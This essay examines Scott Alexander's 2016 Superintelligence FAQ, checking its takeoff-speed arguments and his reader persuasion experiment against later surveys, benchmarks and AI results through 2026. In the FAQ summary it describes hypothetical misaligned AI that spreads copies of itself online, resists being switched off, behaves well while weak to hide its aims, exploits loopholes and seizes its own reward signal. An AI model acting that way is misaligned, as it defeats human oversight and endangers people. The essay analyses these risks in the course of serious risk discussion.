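# Scott Alexander's 2016 Superintelligence FAQ and Its Expectations About AI Takeoff

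## What the FAQ argues and how its first readers responded

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) introduces the danger that very intelligent AI might pose to humanity. It defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Alexander argues that AI could go from below human ability to far above it too quickly for people to deal with the consequences as they arise, and that the resulting system could pursue goals nobody meant to give it. Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, which he continues as Astral Codex Ten. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop in the coming years.

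LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, dates its copy of the FAQ 20 September 2016. Two days later Alexander began an experiment for which he hosted an anonymous copy on Slate Star Codex, and he still called that copy a draft when he reported the results in October. He probably didn't change much afterwards, though it is hard to tell. Another blog reposted long extracts that October as *What is superintelligence?* (2016), with credit to Slate Star Codex, and they match the LessWrong text except for a note that an editor added to the LessWrong copy years later.

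Alexander describes his explanations as loosely adapted from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The three takeoff speeds come from Bostrom, as does the comparison between a village idiot and Einstein (which Bostrom had from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). Alexander left the book's formal apparatus behind. *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's model as a ratio:

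rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected that once AI reached human level, the effort would grow and the difficulty would probably fall. Alexander instead argues by analogy with computer Go, evolution and supercomputers.

In 2016 AI gave little outward cause for alarm. No AI was nearly as flexible across subjects as people are, and according to Alexander none could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. But Google had bought the startup DeepMind for $400 million in 2014, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. Alexander cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.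 (Alexander places Ng at Facebook, but Ng worked at Baidu.) He counters Ng with a survey in which leading AI scientists on average expected human-level AI as early as 2040.

### The argument in order

Alexander spends little time on whether superintelligence is possible. He defines it and lists respected people who take it seriously, including Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He then discusses how suddenly it might arrive. He expects a quick takeoff because of the abrupt rise of Go programs, the small biological distance between ordinary people and geniuses, faster hardware, and AI that improves AI.

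Alexander then asks why anyone should worry about a superintelligence that is only one program in one supercomputer. He answers by comparing people with lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster. People still keep lions in zoos and hold them near extinction, and their only advantage is intelligence. A lone, unequipped person among a pack of lions would die, but a lone superintelligence would have all of human civilization to use. It might persuade people to do things. As a lower bound on what persuasion could achieve, Alexander cites Hitler, who took over a continent with the help of oratory. Or it might spread a virus through the internet that runs copies of the system on every computer, including those that target nuclear weapons, and then bargain for an industrial base of its own. His lower bound for what it could achieve online is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin,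 who turned one post on an internet forum into a multibillion-dollar fortune.

Alexander argues that sealing the system in a cave with no internet connection doesn't help much. A sealed superintelligence is useless, and if its keepers ask it for a cancer cure and inject the answer into millions of people, it is no longer sealed. Precautions taken by twenty teams also don't protect against a careless twenty-first team.

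A commenter on the FAQ objected that if an AI can hack into a missile base, a malicious person can too, and that people are the ones with a long record of killing each other. This objection is fair against the particular scenarios but weaker against the comparison with lions, which is meant to show that the weaker side can't list in advance what the stronger side might do.

Power is a danger only if the system uses it badly. Alexander's case that it might do so rests on the gap between an instruction and what the person giving it had in mind: an AI with the single goal of curing cancer, or of computing digits of pi, could find catastrophic ways to succeed. He then works through the remedies a newcomer is likely to propose:

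- *Switch it off.* A system fixed on its goal has a reason to prevent that.
- *Test it while it is still weak.* A system that expects to grow stronger has a reason to behave well until it does.
- *Give it rules.* It will look for loopholes, and it will be better at finding them than the people who wrote the rules.
- *Tell it to do what people want.* Changing what people want may be easier than curing cancer.

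Alexander answers "Maybe" to a more careful proposal, an AI that follows the desires people have now, before it can tamper with them. Even if that worked, he adds, it would hand enormous power to whoever gives the orders. He would like to see an AI that shares human morality, but he admits that philosophers have never stated human morality precisely enough to enter into a computer.

Alexander therefore calls for research, which he describes with a phrase from Bostrom's book, "Philosophy With A Deadline". He wants to know, for instance, how a program that rewrites its own code can reliably keep its goals, and how to stop a learning system from seizing control of its own reward signal. Three organizations were then working on such questions full-time, and the field had a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars in funding. He argues that early research is vital if superintelligence is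 close and wastes little if it is centuries away.

### Three takeoff speeds

Alexander's definitions of takeoff resemble Bostrom's, but the two men start the clock at different points.

| Takeoff | Alexander: from below human level to far above it | Bostrom: from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Very gradual, over decades or centuries | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Relatively quick; in his example, about a year from below a smart adult to far beyond Einstein | Months or years |
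| Fast | Days or weeks | Minutes to days |

The difference matters for checking the FAQ against events. If an AI took ten years to climb from a child's level to an average adult's and three more days to become superintelligent, that would clearly be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition. By Alexander's wording, it depends on how far below human level the count starts, which he never specifies. He can't mean to count all earlier progress, because his own example of a *moderate* takeoff includes more than four decades of gradual progress before the decisive year.

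Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. Alexander is more guarded and presents runaway self-improvement as one more possibility alongside other reasons for worry. *Superintelligence 6* disputes even Bostrom's argument, chiefly the assumption that an AI project would either grow explosively or soon reach the point where it did most of the work of improving itself.

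### Overpopulation on Mars

Much of Alexander's case for early work depends on the speed of takeoff. He grants that if takeoff is slow, planning now is about as silly as Ng suggested, because people decades from now will have seen the trend coming and will have far more to plan with. A moderate or fast takeoff would remove that time to prepare, which he illustrates by taking Ng's joke literally.

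Alexander imagines a Mars colony that starts with 100 people and doubles every twenty years, on a planet with room for 10 billion. The colonists decide to worry about overpopulation only when Mars is 75% full. By his figures, they reach that point after 458 years and the limit after 464, which leaves them six years to solve a planetary crisis.

His arithmetic is off. After *t* years the population is 100 × 2^(*t*/20), which reaches 7.5 billion after about 523 years and 10 billion after about 532. The colonists therefore have 20 × log₂(4/3), or about 8.3 years, between the two. His moral still holds, because this interval is the same however many colonists there were at the start. An alarm set at 1% of capacity would have given them 133 years.

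The comparison has a more serious weakness than its arithmetic. The Martians know their growth rate and their limit, so the first generation could have calculated the date of the crash, but nobody in 2016 had a similar formula for AI. That uncertainty arguably makes early work more urgent, and Alexander reasons this way when he closes by saying that little would be lost by starting research too early. But this argument rests on uncertainty, and the Martian exponential only illustrates how little time can remain when people recognize a danger late.

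### The persuasion experiment

Alexander wanted to know which essay on AI risk best convinced newcomers, and whether such essays change minds. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), posted on 22 September, he asked readers of Slate Star Codex to read one of five essays and answer some questions. He assigned the essays by the last digit of each reader's birth date, and those with a 2 or a 3 got the draft FAQ. Three other groups got essays on AI risk, one from the blog Wait But Why, one by Lyle Cantor and one by Michael Cohen. The fifth group got a control essay by Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about a tenth of readers felt fairly sure whose work they had read. About 3,000 people took part, and 70% of them said they finished their essay.

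Alexander had decided beforehand that his main measure would be readers' overall concern about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* he reported an average rise of about 0.5 points. The four essays on AI risk raised concern significantly more than the control did, but did not differ significantly from one another. Relatively few of the people whose concern rose by three points or more had read the FAQ. He suggested that people send their friends the Wait But Why essay, though he said this risked overinterpreting noise.

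He also asked how likely readers thought each link in the argument was, again from 1 to 10. These averages pool the essays.

| How likely is it that... | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
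| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers doubted a fast takeoff most. They found it quite believable that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence within a generation, but much less believable that it would do so within a year. Alexander took some comfort from this because he thought the argument did not strictly require a fast takeoff or human-level AI this century. The general claim that superintelligence is dangerous does indeed require neither. In the FAQ, however, he used a fast takeoff to explain the urgency, and reasoned that a slow one would make planning in 2016 pointless.

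A month later, Alexander surveyed the same readers again in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016). About two thirds of the effect remained, as concern had risen by roughly 0.5 points and then fallen by 0.2. The form at first had no option for birth dates ending in 8, which left out half the control group, but Alexander fixed this after a reader noticed.

The effects were small, and the participants were an unusual group. They were Alexander's own readers, 60% of whom already knew the debate fairly well and only about 2% of whom had never heard of it, so the experiment is a poor test of how an introduction affects people new to him or to the debate. (The 38% who knew only a little moved by 0.8 points, which he did not consider clearly different from the rest.) All the answers were self-reported. One commenter suspected that people were being polite to a writer they liked, and wondered whether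 the result would hold for "someone less beloved". Alexander had given only half the sample a questionnaire before the reading, so the others had no earlier number to raise. Both halves had similar results, which is better evidence against anchoring than against politeness.

Another commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, a dropout rate of 35%. Alexander correctly replied that the initial rise happened within a single sitting. Dropout is more likely to have distorted the figure for one month later, because the people who skipped the second survey may have been those whose interest had faded.

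Readers debated the argument itself in the comments. Deiseach could not see how a machine would "decide" to do anything unless it was conscious; another commenter replied that steam engines used to blow up without deciding to. Matt M, who had read the essay labeled B (the FAQ, judging by the order in which Alexander lists the five essays), proposed reordering the AI's goals, with "don't do anything more than a third of humans would find distasteful" at the top and its actual task at the bottom. Raemon answered that this top goal is far harder to program than the task, and that an AI could satisfy it by slowly changing what people find distasteful.

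### Later use on LessWrong

The FAQ remained in use after an experiment ranked it no better than its rivals. It is the first post in *Futurism and Forecasting*, LessWrong's collection of Alexander's posts on the future, and is near the top of the forum's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* page. In April 2023, when a surge of new users was straining the moderators, advice in the thread *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* recommended it as "a good primer" for people who wanted to post their views on AI.

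Raemon, who had long used the FAQ to explain the basics, still sent it to laymen in 2023 but wished for something more current. Another commenter found it suspicious that nobody had written a replacement and asked whether the case for AI risk was simply weak. Raemon's explanation was that plenty of people had written similar things, but none quite filled the same niche, and that Alexander's prose is hard to update without copying it.

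LessWrong has added two editor's notes to the FAQ. The first, at the top, warns that the FAQ is several years out of date and omits systems such as GPT-4, though the editor still considers it a solid introduction for laymen. The second follows the passage about first-grade reading tests and lists what GPT-4 can do, from writing programs and poetry to outscoring 89% of people on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam. Both notes correct Alexander's description of the technology but make no changes to his argument. The notes are now out of date too, since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

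## Timing and the climb through the human range

Few of the years in the FAQ are forecasts. Alexander cites a survey that put human-level AI as early as 2040, and elsewhere he allows that superintelligence may be decades to centuries away. The milestones he dates between 2020 and 2190, such as computers as smart as rats in 2020, belong to invented examples and are not a fair test of his accuracy. A better test is his view that AI might take very little time to go from the level of the least capable people to that of the most capable.

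### The survey behind 2040

Alexander doesn't name the survey, but it is probably the one Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people to say when a machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. They also asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years and within thirty. The table gives each group's median answers.

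| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
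| Everyone | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Alexander's 2040 matches the bottom row, but he attributes it to "leading AI scientists". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. Their median was 2050. The overall median is earlier because the largest group came from conferences whose participants were already committed to pursuing general AI. Alexander's "on average" is true of the median but not of the mean, which was 2081 because some respondents chose dates centuries away.

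Alexander also reports that the scientists expected above-human-level AI to follow "shortly after", which is hard to reconcile with the survey figures. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence only a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years of human-level AI, and a 5% chance within two. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely.

It is too early to check the 2040 date. Müller and Bostrom warned that such predictions tend to land about 25 years ahead no matter when someone asks, and 2040 was 27 years ahead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues, reports a much larger survey that asked a stricter question. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier the answer had been 2060. The 2023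 respondents replied before nearly all of the results described below.

### Computer Go, fifty years later

In his example of a moderate takeoff, Alexander imagines that AI has the vaguely human-like abilities of a young child in 2047, is still short of a smart adult in late 2065, and is far beyond Einstein in 2066. He got these years by adding fifty to dates from the history of computer Go. In 1997 the program Handtalk beat an 11-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start. As of September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol.

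Alexander stresses the last six months of this history, but Go programs spent the eighteen years before that climbing from below a good child to just below the professionals, which is most of the human range. The analogy therefore supports a sudden final stage better than a sudden climb through the whole range. If general AI repeated the pattern, people would have eighteen years between a childlike AI and one that nearly matched a smart adult, which would be a long warning if anyone recognized it.

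### Two scales at two points a year

Alexander's second argument uses an invented scale of intelligence, and he warns in capitals that IQ doesn't work this way. He supposes that computers start at the level of a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year. He calculates when they would pass each milestone, then changes the milestones' positions on the scale and calculates again.

| Level | First scale | Alexander's year | Correct year | Second scale | Alexander's year |
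|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 2185 | 110 | 2060 |

In the first schedule, the dates from the chimp onwards are five years too late, because gaining twenty points at two a year takes ten years and Alexander allows fifteen. The later gaps are correct, and so is the whole second schedule.

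Computers improve at the same speed on both of Alexander's scales, but he puts people much further apart on the first. There, Einstein is 100 points above the average person, so AI takes fifty years to climb from average to Einstein, and people have decades to work with it as an equal. On the second scale the gap is 2 points, which AI crosses in one year.

Alexander prefers the second scale because of evolution. By his account, evolution needed about fifty million years and major changes to the brain to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, but only about five million years and minor changes to get from chimps to humans. The step from an average person to Einstein took no further evolution, only random variation in the existing human brain. That step may therefore be small for engineers too.

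Alexander doesn't apply this argument consistently. If fifty million years of evolution put chimps 30 points above rats, then five million years should put humans only 3 points above chimps, but he puts the village idiot 30 points above them. His second scale is therefore a compromise between evolutionary time and intuition.

It also conflates how much design work it takes to build a mind with what that mind can do. Anna Salamon separated the two in a 2008 comment on the essay where Yudkowsky set out the comparison. Humans are obviously close together in design, but they may still be far apart in what they can accomplish. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged much further to the right on his chart. Yudkowsky granted that his case was less obvious for accomplishment, though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought.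 The distinction is crucial to Alexander's schedule because a small difference in design shortens the climb only if AI developers advance through designs at a steady rate, and he gives no reason to expect that.

### Alexander's doubts in 2017

A year after the FAQ, Alexander returned to this argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He quoted his own passage on Go to show how convincing he had found the argument, then discussed data Grace had collected that contradicted it. Chess programs had taken about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. Alexander found her evidence "overall very convincing" and asked how it could be true if people are so alike.

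Grace attributed the variation in human ability to harmful mutations. Each generation acquires new ones, so people will differ however hard the brain is to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part makes a machine worse, however hard it was to design. Alexander thought this didn't address the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looked immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

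He suggested that brains may be so specialized for other work that people play chess very inefficiently, like a child who has to build a calculator in Minecraft because her parents have locked everything else on an expensive computer. If so, a weak player and a champion could differ enormously in how much of the brain they use for the game. But driving uses abilities that brains are built for, and self-driving cars had also stalled somewhere between the worst and best drivers.

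Another possibility was that computers are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that only their average performance is at a human level. Alexander agreed that this happens but was surprised that the average should fall within the human range so often. A commenter's good answer was that people only hold contests between humans and computers at tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

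The best explanation, it seemed to him, was that the human range really is immense. He compared humans with whales, whose range of sizes is far greater than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. If he was right, steady progress would take a long time to cross the human range in common sense or scientific planning, as it had in chess. He also worried that if evolution produced so much extra intelligence so quickly, intelligence might be easy to scale up once someone has the basic recipe. He reached no firm view, but in the essay he withdrew much of the confidence behind the FAQ's second scale.

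### Language models on the climb

The longest record for language models is in mathematics. In 2021 they solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of school competition questions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) and also tested people on it. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Forecasters expected models to reach about 52% by 2025. By then the best models were above 97% on a 500-problem subset, and in the summer of 2025 two systems built on language models reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

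AI systems then moved on to problems no human had solved. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

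In mathematics, AI went from well below an unenthusiastic student to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about five years, far faster than it progressed in chess or Go. Alexander's second scale also allows about five years between the village idiot and Einstein, while his first allows seventy. The match is partly luck, since his rate of two points a year was arbitrary. The climb still took far longer than a few days. In an essay about OpenAI, Alexander had illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow at the start of January and, a month later, has proved the Riemann hypothesis and is building a ring around the sun. The actual proof came after years of visible progress, and a professional mathematician worked on it with the AI.

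Models have climbed faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which they have to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That is a startling rise for eight months, but people can do all of these tasks, so a perfect score means that the model has caught up with them on this test, and we can't infer from it how long the climb from an average person to Einstein takes. The thirty-point difference between the two setups also shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

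The same model does badly at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, pure guessing would give a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between models mean little. Still, these results show no sign of the improvement seen on ARC-AGI-3 over the same months.

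This looks a lot like the explanation Alexander partly accepted in 2017. Models are far above most people at some things and below them at others, so it is hard to give one date for when AI passed the village idiot or will pass Einstein.

### The village idiot and Einstein in 2025

In 2025 a user of X wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but wrote that his peers had made a clear bet against him on this point and he had won it. (He probably meant a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the Mathematical Olympiad.) He added that the stretch between the two made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot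 only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, posted about the exchange on LessWrong. He had long regarded the claim as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his circle being badly wrong about AI, and he thought they had never publicly acknowledged the error. Another participant, Adam Scholl, was puzzled because he understood the original essay to be about how much room there is *above* Einstein, and recent models provide no evidence about that. Shlegeris said he had been sloppy and withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky then told him he hadn't needed to withdraw it, because the concession had in fact been about how long the climb takes.

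It is fair to read the 2008 essay as a claim about how much room there is above human intelligence, but that reading isn't a defense of the FAQ. Alexander turned the distances between levels of intelligence into dates, with AI matching an average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and his conclusion about how little time people would have depends on those dates.

Whether five years counts as a small error depends on what people had expected. One participant, who had worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remembered a much stronger claim, that AI would go from almost no intellectual ability to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Others replied that present models may be a special case, because training on human writing takes them quickly to a roughly human level, and after that each advance needs new research. They argued that the old chart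 could still describe some future kind of AI. They may be right, but then almost no evidence from today's models could count against the chart.

Another LessWrong user suggested treating GPT-2 as roughly a chimp and GPT-4 as already above the village idiot. On Alexander's second scale, the climb from chimp to village idiot takes three times as long as the climb from village idiot to Einstein. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, so an Einstein-level model should have followed about sixteen months later, in 2024, but none did. With Yudkowsky's later date for the village idiot, the same calculation gives 2026, the year of the Riemann proof. The predicted date depends almost entirely on which models get which labels, and nobody has a good way to assign them.

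### Alexander's exchange with Steven Pinker

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that such a scale means anything. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called most scenarios of AI doom preposterous, partly because they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing AI. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

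Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied with a simpler argument than the one in the FAQ. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no reason to think it will stop just short of human level. This argument, unlike the FAQ's, doesn't depend on people being close together on the intelligence scale, because a wide human range would only delay the result.

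He also defends the scale itself. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar general factor in rats and primates. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best are also among the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. He reminds Pinker of a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander had expected them to, and GPT-4 did.

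Alexander has the much better record on whether models would improve, but his evidence for a single scale is weaker. Developers gave each GPT generation more computing power and better training, so almost any two skills would rise together from GPT-2 to GPT-6, even if they were largely unrelated. A general factor is also compatible with very uneven abilities, so a model could master ARC-AGI-3 and still fail at TASTE.

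Pinker continued the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November 2026, three days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof does little to weaken Pinker's point about observation and experiment, because a mathematical proof requires neither. A computer can check it in full without waiting for a cell culture to grow or a patient to recover. AI may therefore take considerably longer to climb through the human range in medicine or engineering than it did in mathematics.

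## Faster hardware and self-improvement as routes to a fast takeoff

Alexander's case for a moderate takeoff depends on people being close together in intelligence. His case for a fast takeoff, one lasting days or weeks, requires something that abruptly speeds AI up once it reaches human level. He suggests somebody might move the program to a much bigger computer, or the program might improve itself.

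### A human-level AI on a bigger computer

AlphaGo used about 0.5 petaflops when it beat Lee Sedol, and the fastest supercomputer of 2016, China's TaihuLight, could reach almost 100. (A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, though the FAQ mistakenly says a trillion.) Alexander imagines that Google builds a human-level AI on hardware like AlphaGo's and the Chinese government transfers it to TaihuLight, which is 200 times more powerful.

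The AI might then become smarter. Alexander notes that brain size correlates with intelligence, both between species and between people. He also argues that evolution must have made humans mainly by adding neurons, because the "few hundred thousand years since australopithecines" left no time for complicated new algorithms. But the australopithecines died out well over a million years ago, so evolution had several times longer than he allows. He wonders whether the move might raise an AI's IQ from 100 to 200 or 300, but admits it is hard to say.

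Alexander's other route to a fast takeoff requires no gain in intelligence. On a computer 200 times faster, the AI would have the same thoughts 200 times faster. If it had been making one Einstein-level breakthrough every five years, it would now make one every nine days, which he rounds to a week.

Alexander then extrapolates from the top supercomputer of 2016, which by his account was a hundred times faster than that of 2006. If progress continued at that rate, the top machine of 2026 would be a hundred times faster again. The actual increase was smaller. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the speed of the November leader as 2.198 exaflops, about 22 times Alexander's figure for TaihuLight. The top speed therefore doubled roughly every 27 months, not every 18 months as his forecast required. This hardly weakens his argument,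 since his imaginary Einstein would still make a breakthrough every ten hours instead of every two.

The ranking also misses much of the growth in computing for AI. Only 27 systems were new to the November list, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centers buying up the new hardware.

The argument is weaker in its step from more petaflops to faster thought. LineShine gets its speed from nearly 13.8 million processor cores working at once, which helps only with work that can be divided into parts. A language model writes its answer in pieces that each depend on the ones before, which limits how much extra chips can speed up a single line of reasoning.

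Language models also get most of their ability from training, so moving a finished model to a bigger computer doesn't change what it has learned. Its new owner could run it somewhat faster, run many more copies, or let it reason for longer before answering. Longer reasoning does seem to make models more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that models trained to reason at length made a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But developers were also using more reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the time, so longer reasoning may not explain all of the improvement, and one of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. For a large jump in intelligence, the Chinese government in Alexander's story would probably have to train a new model, which can take months on a large cluster.

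Copies can still be very useful. In September 2026 dozens of AI agents, all running the same internal Anthropic model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 11 days they produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort toward the same goal since 2024. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, he congratulated Anthropic and noted that the agents had followed a 1995 exposition, while he was formalizing a more modern proof. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how 1,000 agents running a newer model later reproduced the result.

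This task suited many agents because mathematicians had already found the proof, it divides into thousands of pieces, and an agent can use Lean to check immediately whether its piece is correct. Finding a better way to train AI is harder to divide among many agents, because researchers have to run experiments to learn whether an idea works.

### Ninety days to infinity

Alexander's "final, very concerning reason" to expect a fast takeoff is that an AI as smart as Einstein might study AI instead of physics. He supposes that it starts by making forty breakthroughs a year, or one every nine days, and that each makes it 10% faster. The first comes around 10 January, the second on the 18th and the third on the 25th. By late on 29 March, the AI is making one every second.

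If each interval is 0.9 times as long as the one before, the intervals add up to a finite total:

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ... = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

Infinitely many breakthroughs would fit into those 90 days. Alexander calls this growth exponential, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity on any date. In his example the rate on day *t* is 10/(90 − *t*) breakthroughs a day, which is hyperbolic growth and blows up on day 90. (Strictly, a 10% gain in speed divides each interval by 1.1 and gives 99 days, but his dates fit 90 better.)

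The curve rises slowly at first. The rate of breakthroughs takes 45 days to double, and the AI makes only about 129 breakthroughs before it reaches one a second, ten seconds before the curve would reach infinity. Alexander doesn't expect the rate to become infinite. He says the cycle would stop at some physical limit or at a problem that even a mind far beyond Einstein's couldn't solve.

He leaves out the possibility that each discovery is harder than the last. Suppose every breakthrough takes *d* times as much thinking as the previous one. Each interval is then 0.9*d* times as long as the one before, and the total is 9/(1 − 0.9*d*) days if 0.9*d* is less than 1.

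| Difficulty of each breakthrough relative to the last (*d*) | Length of each interval relative to the last | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 90 days |
| 1.05 | 0.945 | About 164 days |
| 1.10 | 0.99 | 900 days |
| 10/9 (about 1.111) | 1 | Never; one breakthrough every nine days |
| 1.15 | 1.035 | Never; breakthroughs become rarer |

A difference of about 6% in *d* is enough to change the outcome from a blow-up within half a year to no blow-up at all. In 2016, nobody knew the value of *d* or had much reason to think it would stay constant.

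Alexander asks himself whether he is "just following an exponential trend line off a cliff". He agrees this is a risk, but replies that such trends sometimes continue when it seems they can't. His examples are economic growth and Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His figures for both are not quite accurate. He says the world economy now doubles about every ten years, though in 2022 he put the doubling time at about 25 years. And if the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every eighteen months from 500 in 1965, it would have reached about five trillion by 2015. The ten billion he mentions is closer to a doubling every two years. The examples still support his modest conclusion that a ridiculous-looking trend can be right, and he claims no more than that for the self-improvement loop, which he calls "just one more possibility".

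### Critical mass

Alexander writes that the self-improvement loop would look like a critical mass to human programmers. Advances in AI would bring only modest benefits until they reached a critical level, beyond which any tiny improvement would set off self-improvement all the way to the limit.

By 2022 Alexander had doubts about this picture. His *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a long argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. He thought people would build AI that was mediocre at improving itself before they built AI that was great at it, so they would see the acceleration coming. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work so smoothly. In a nuclear chain reaction, neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce enormously different results.

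The table above supports Yudkowsky on the mathematics, because a small change in *d* can decide whether there is a blow-up. Alexander had trouble with the metaphor because discoveries aren't lost the way neutrons are, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is "critical" in some sense. The speed of takeoff then depends on how long the improvements take. He imagined Elon Musk swapping his brain for an equally capable computer that he can edit, and needing a year to gain his first IQ point. The second might take longer, because Musk has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now a little smarter. Alexander cited research suggesting that science usually needs exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. This suggests that later improvements would take longer, although he thought other factors were outweighing this effect in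 AI.

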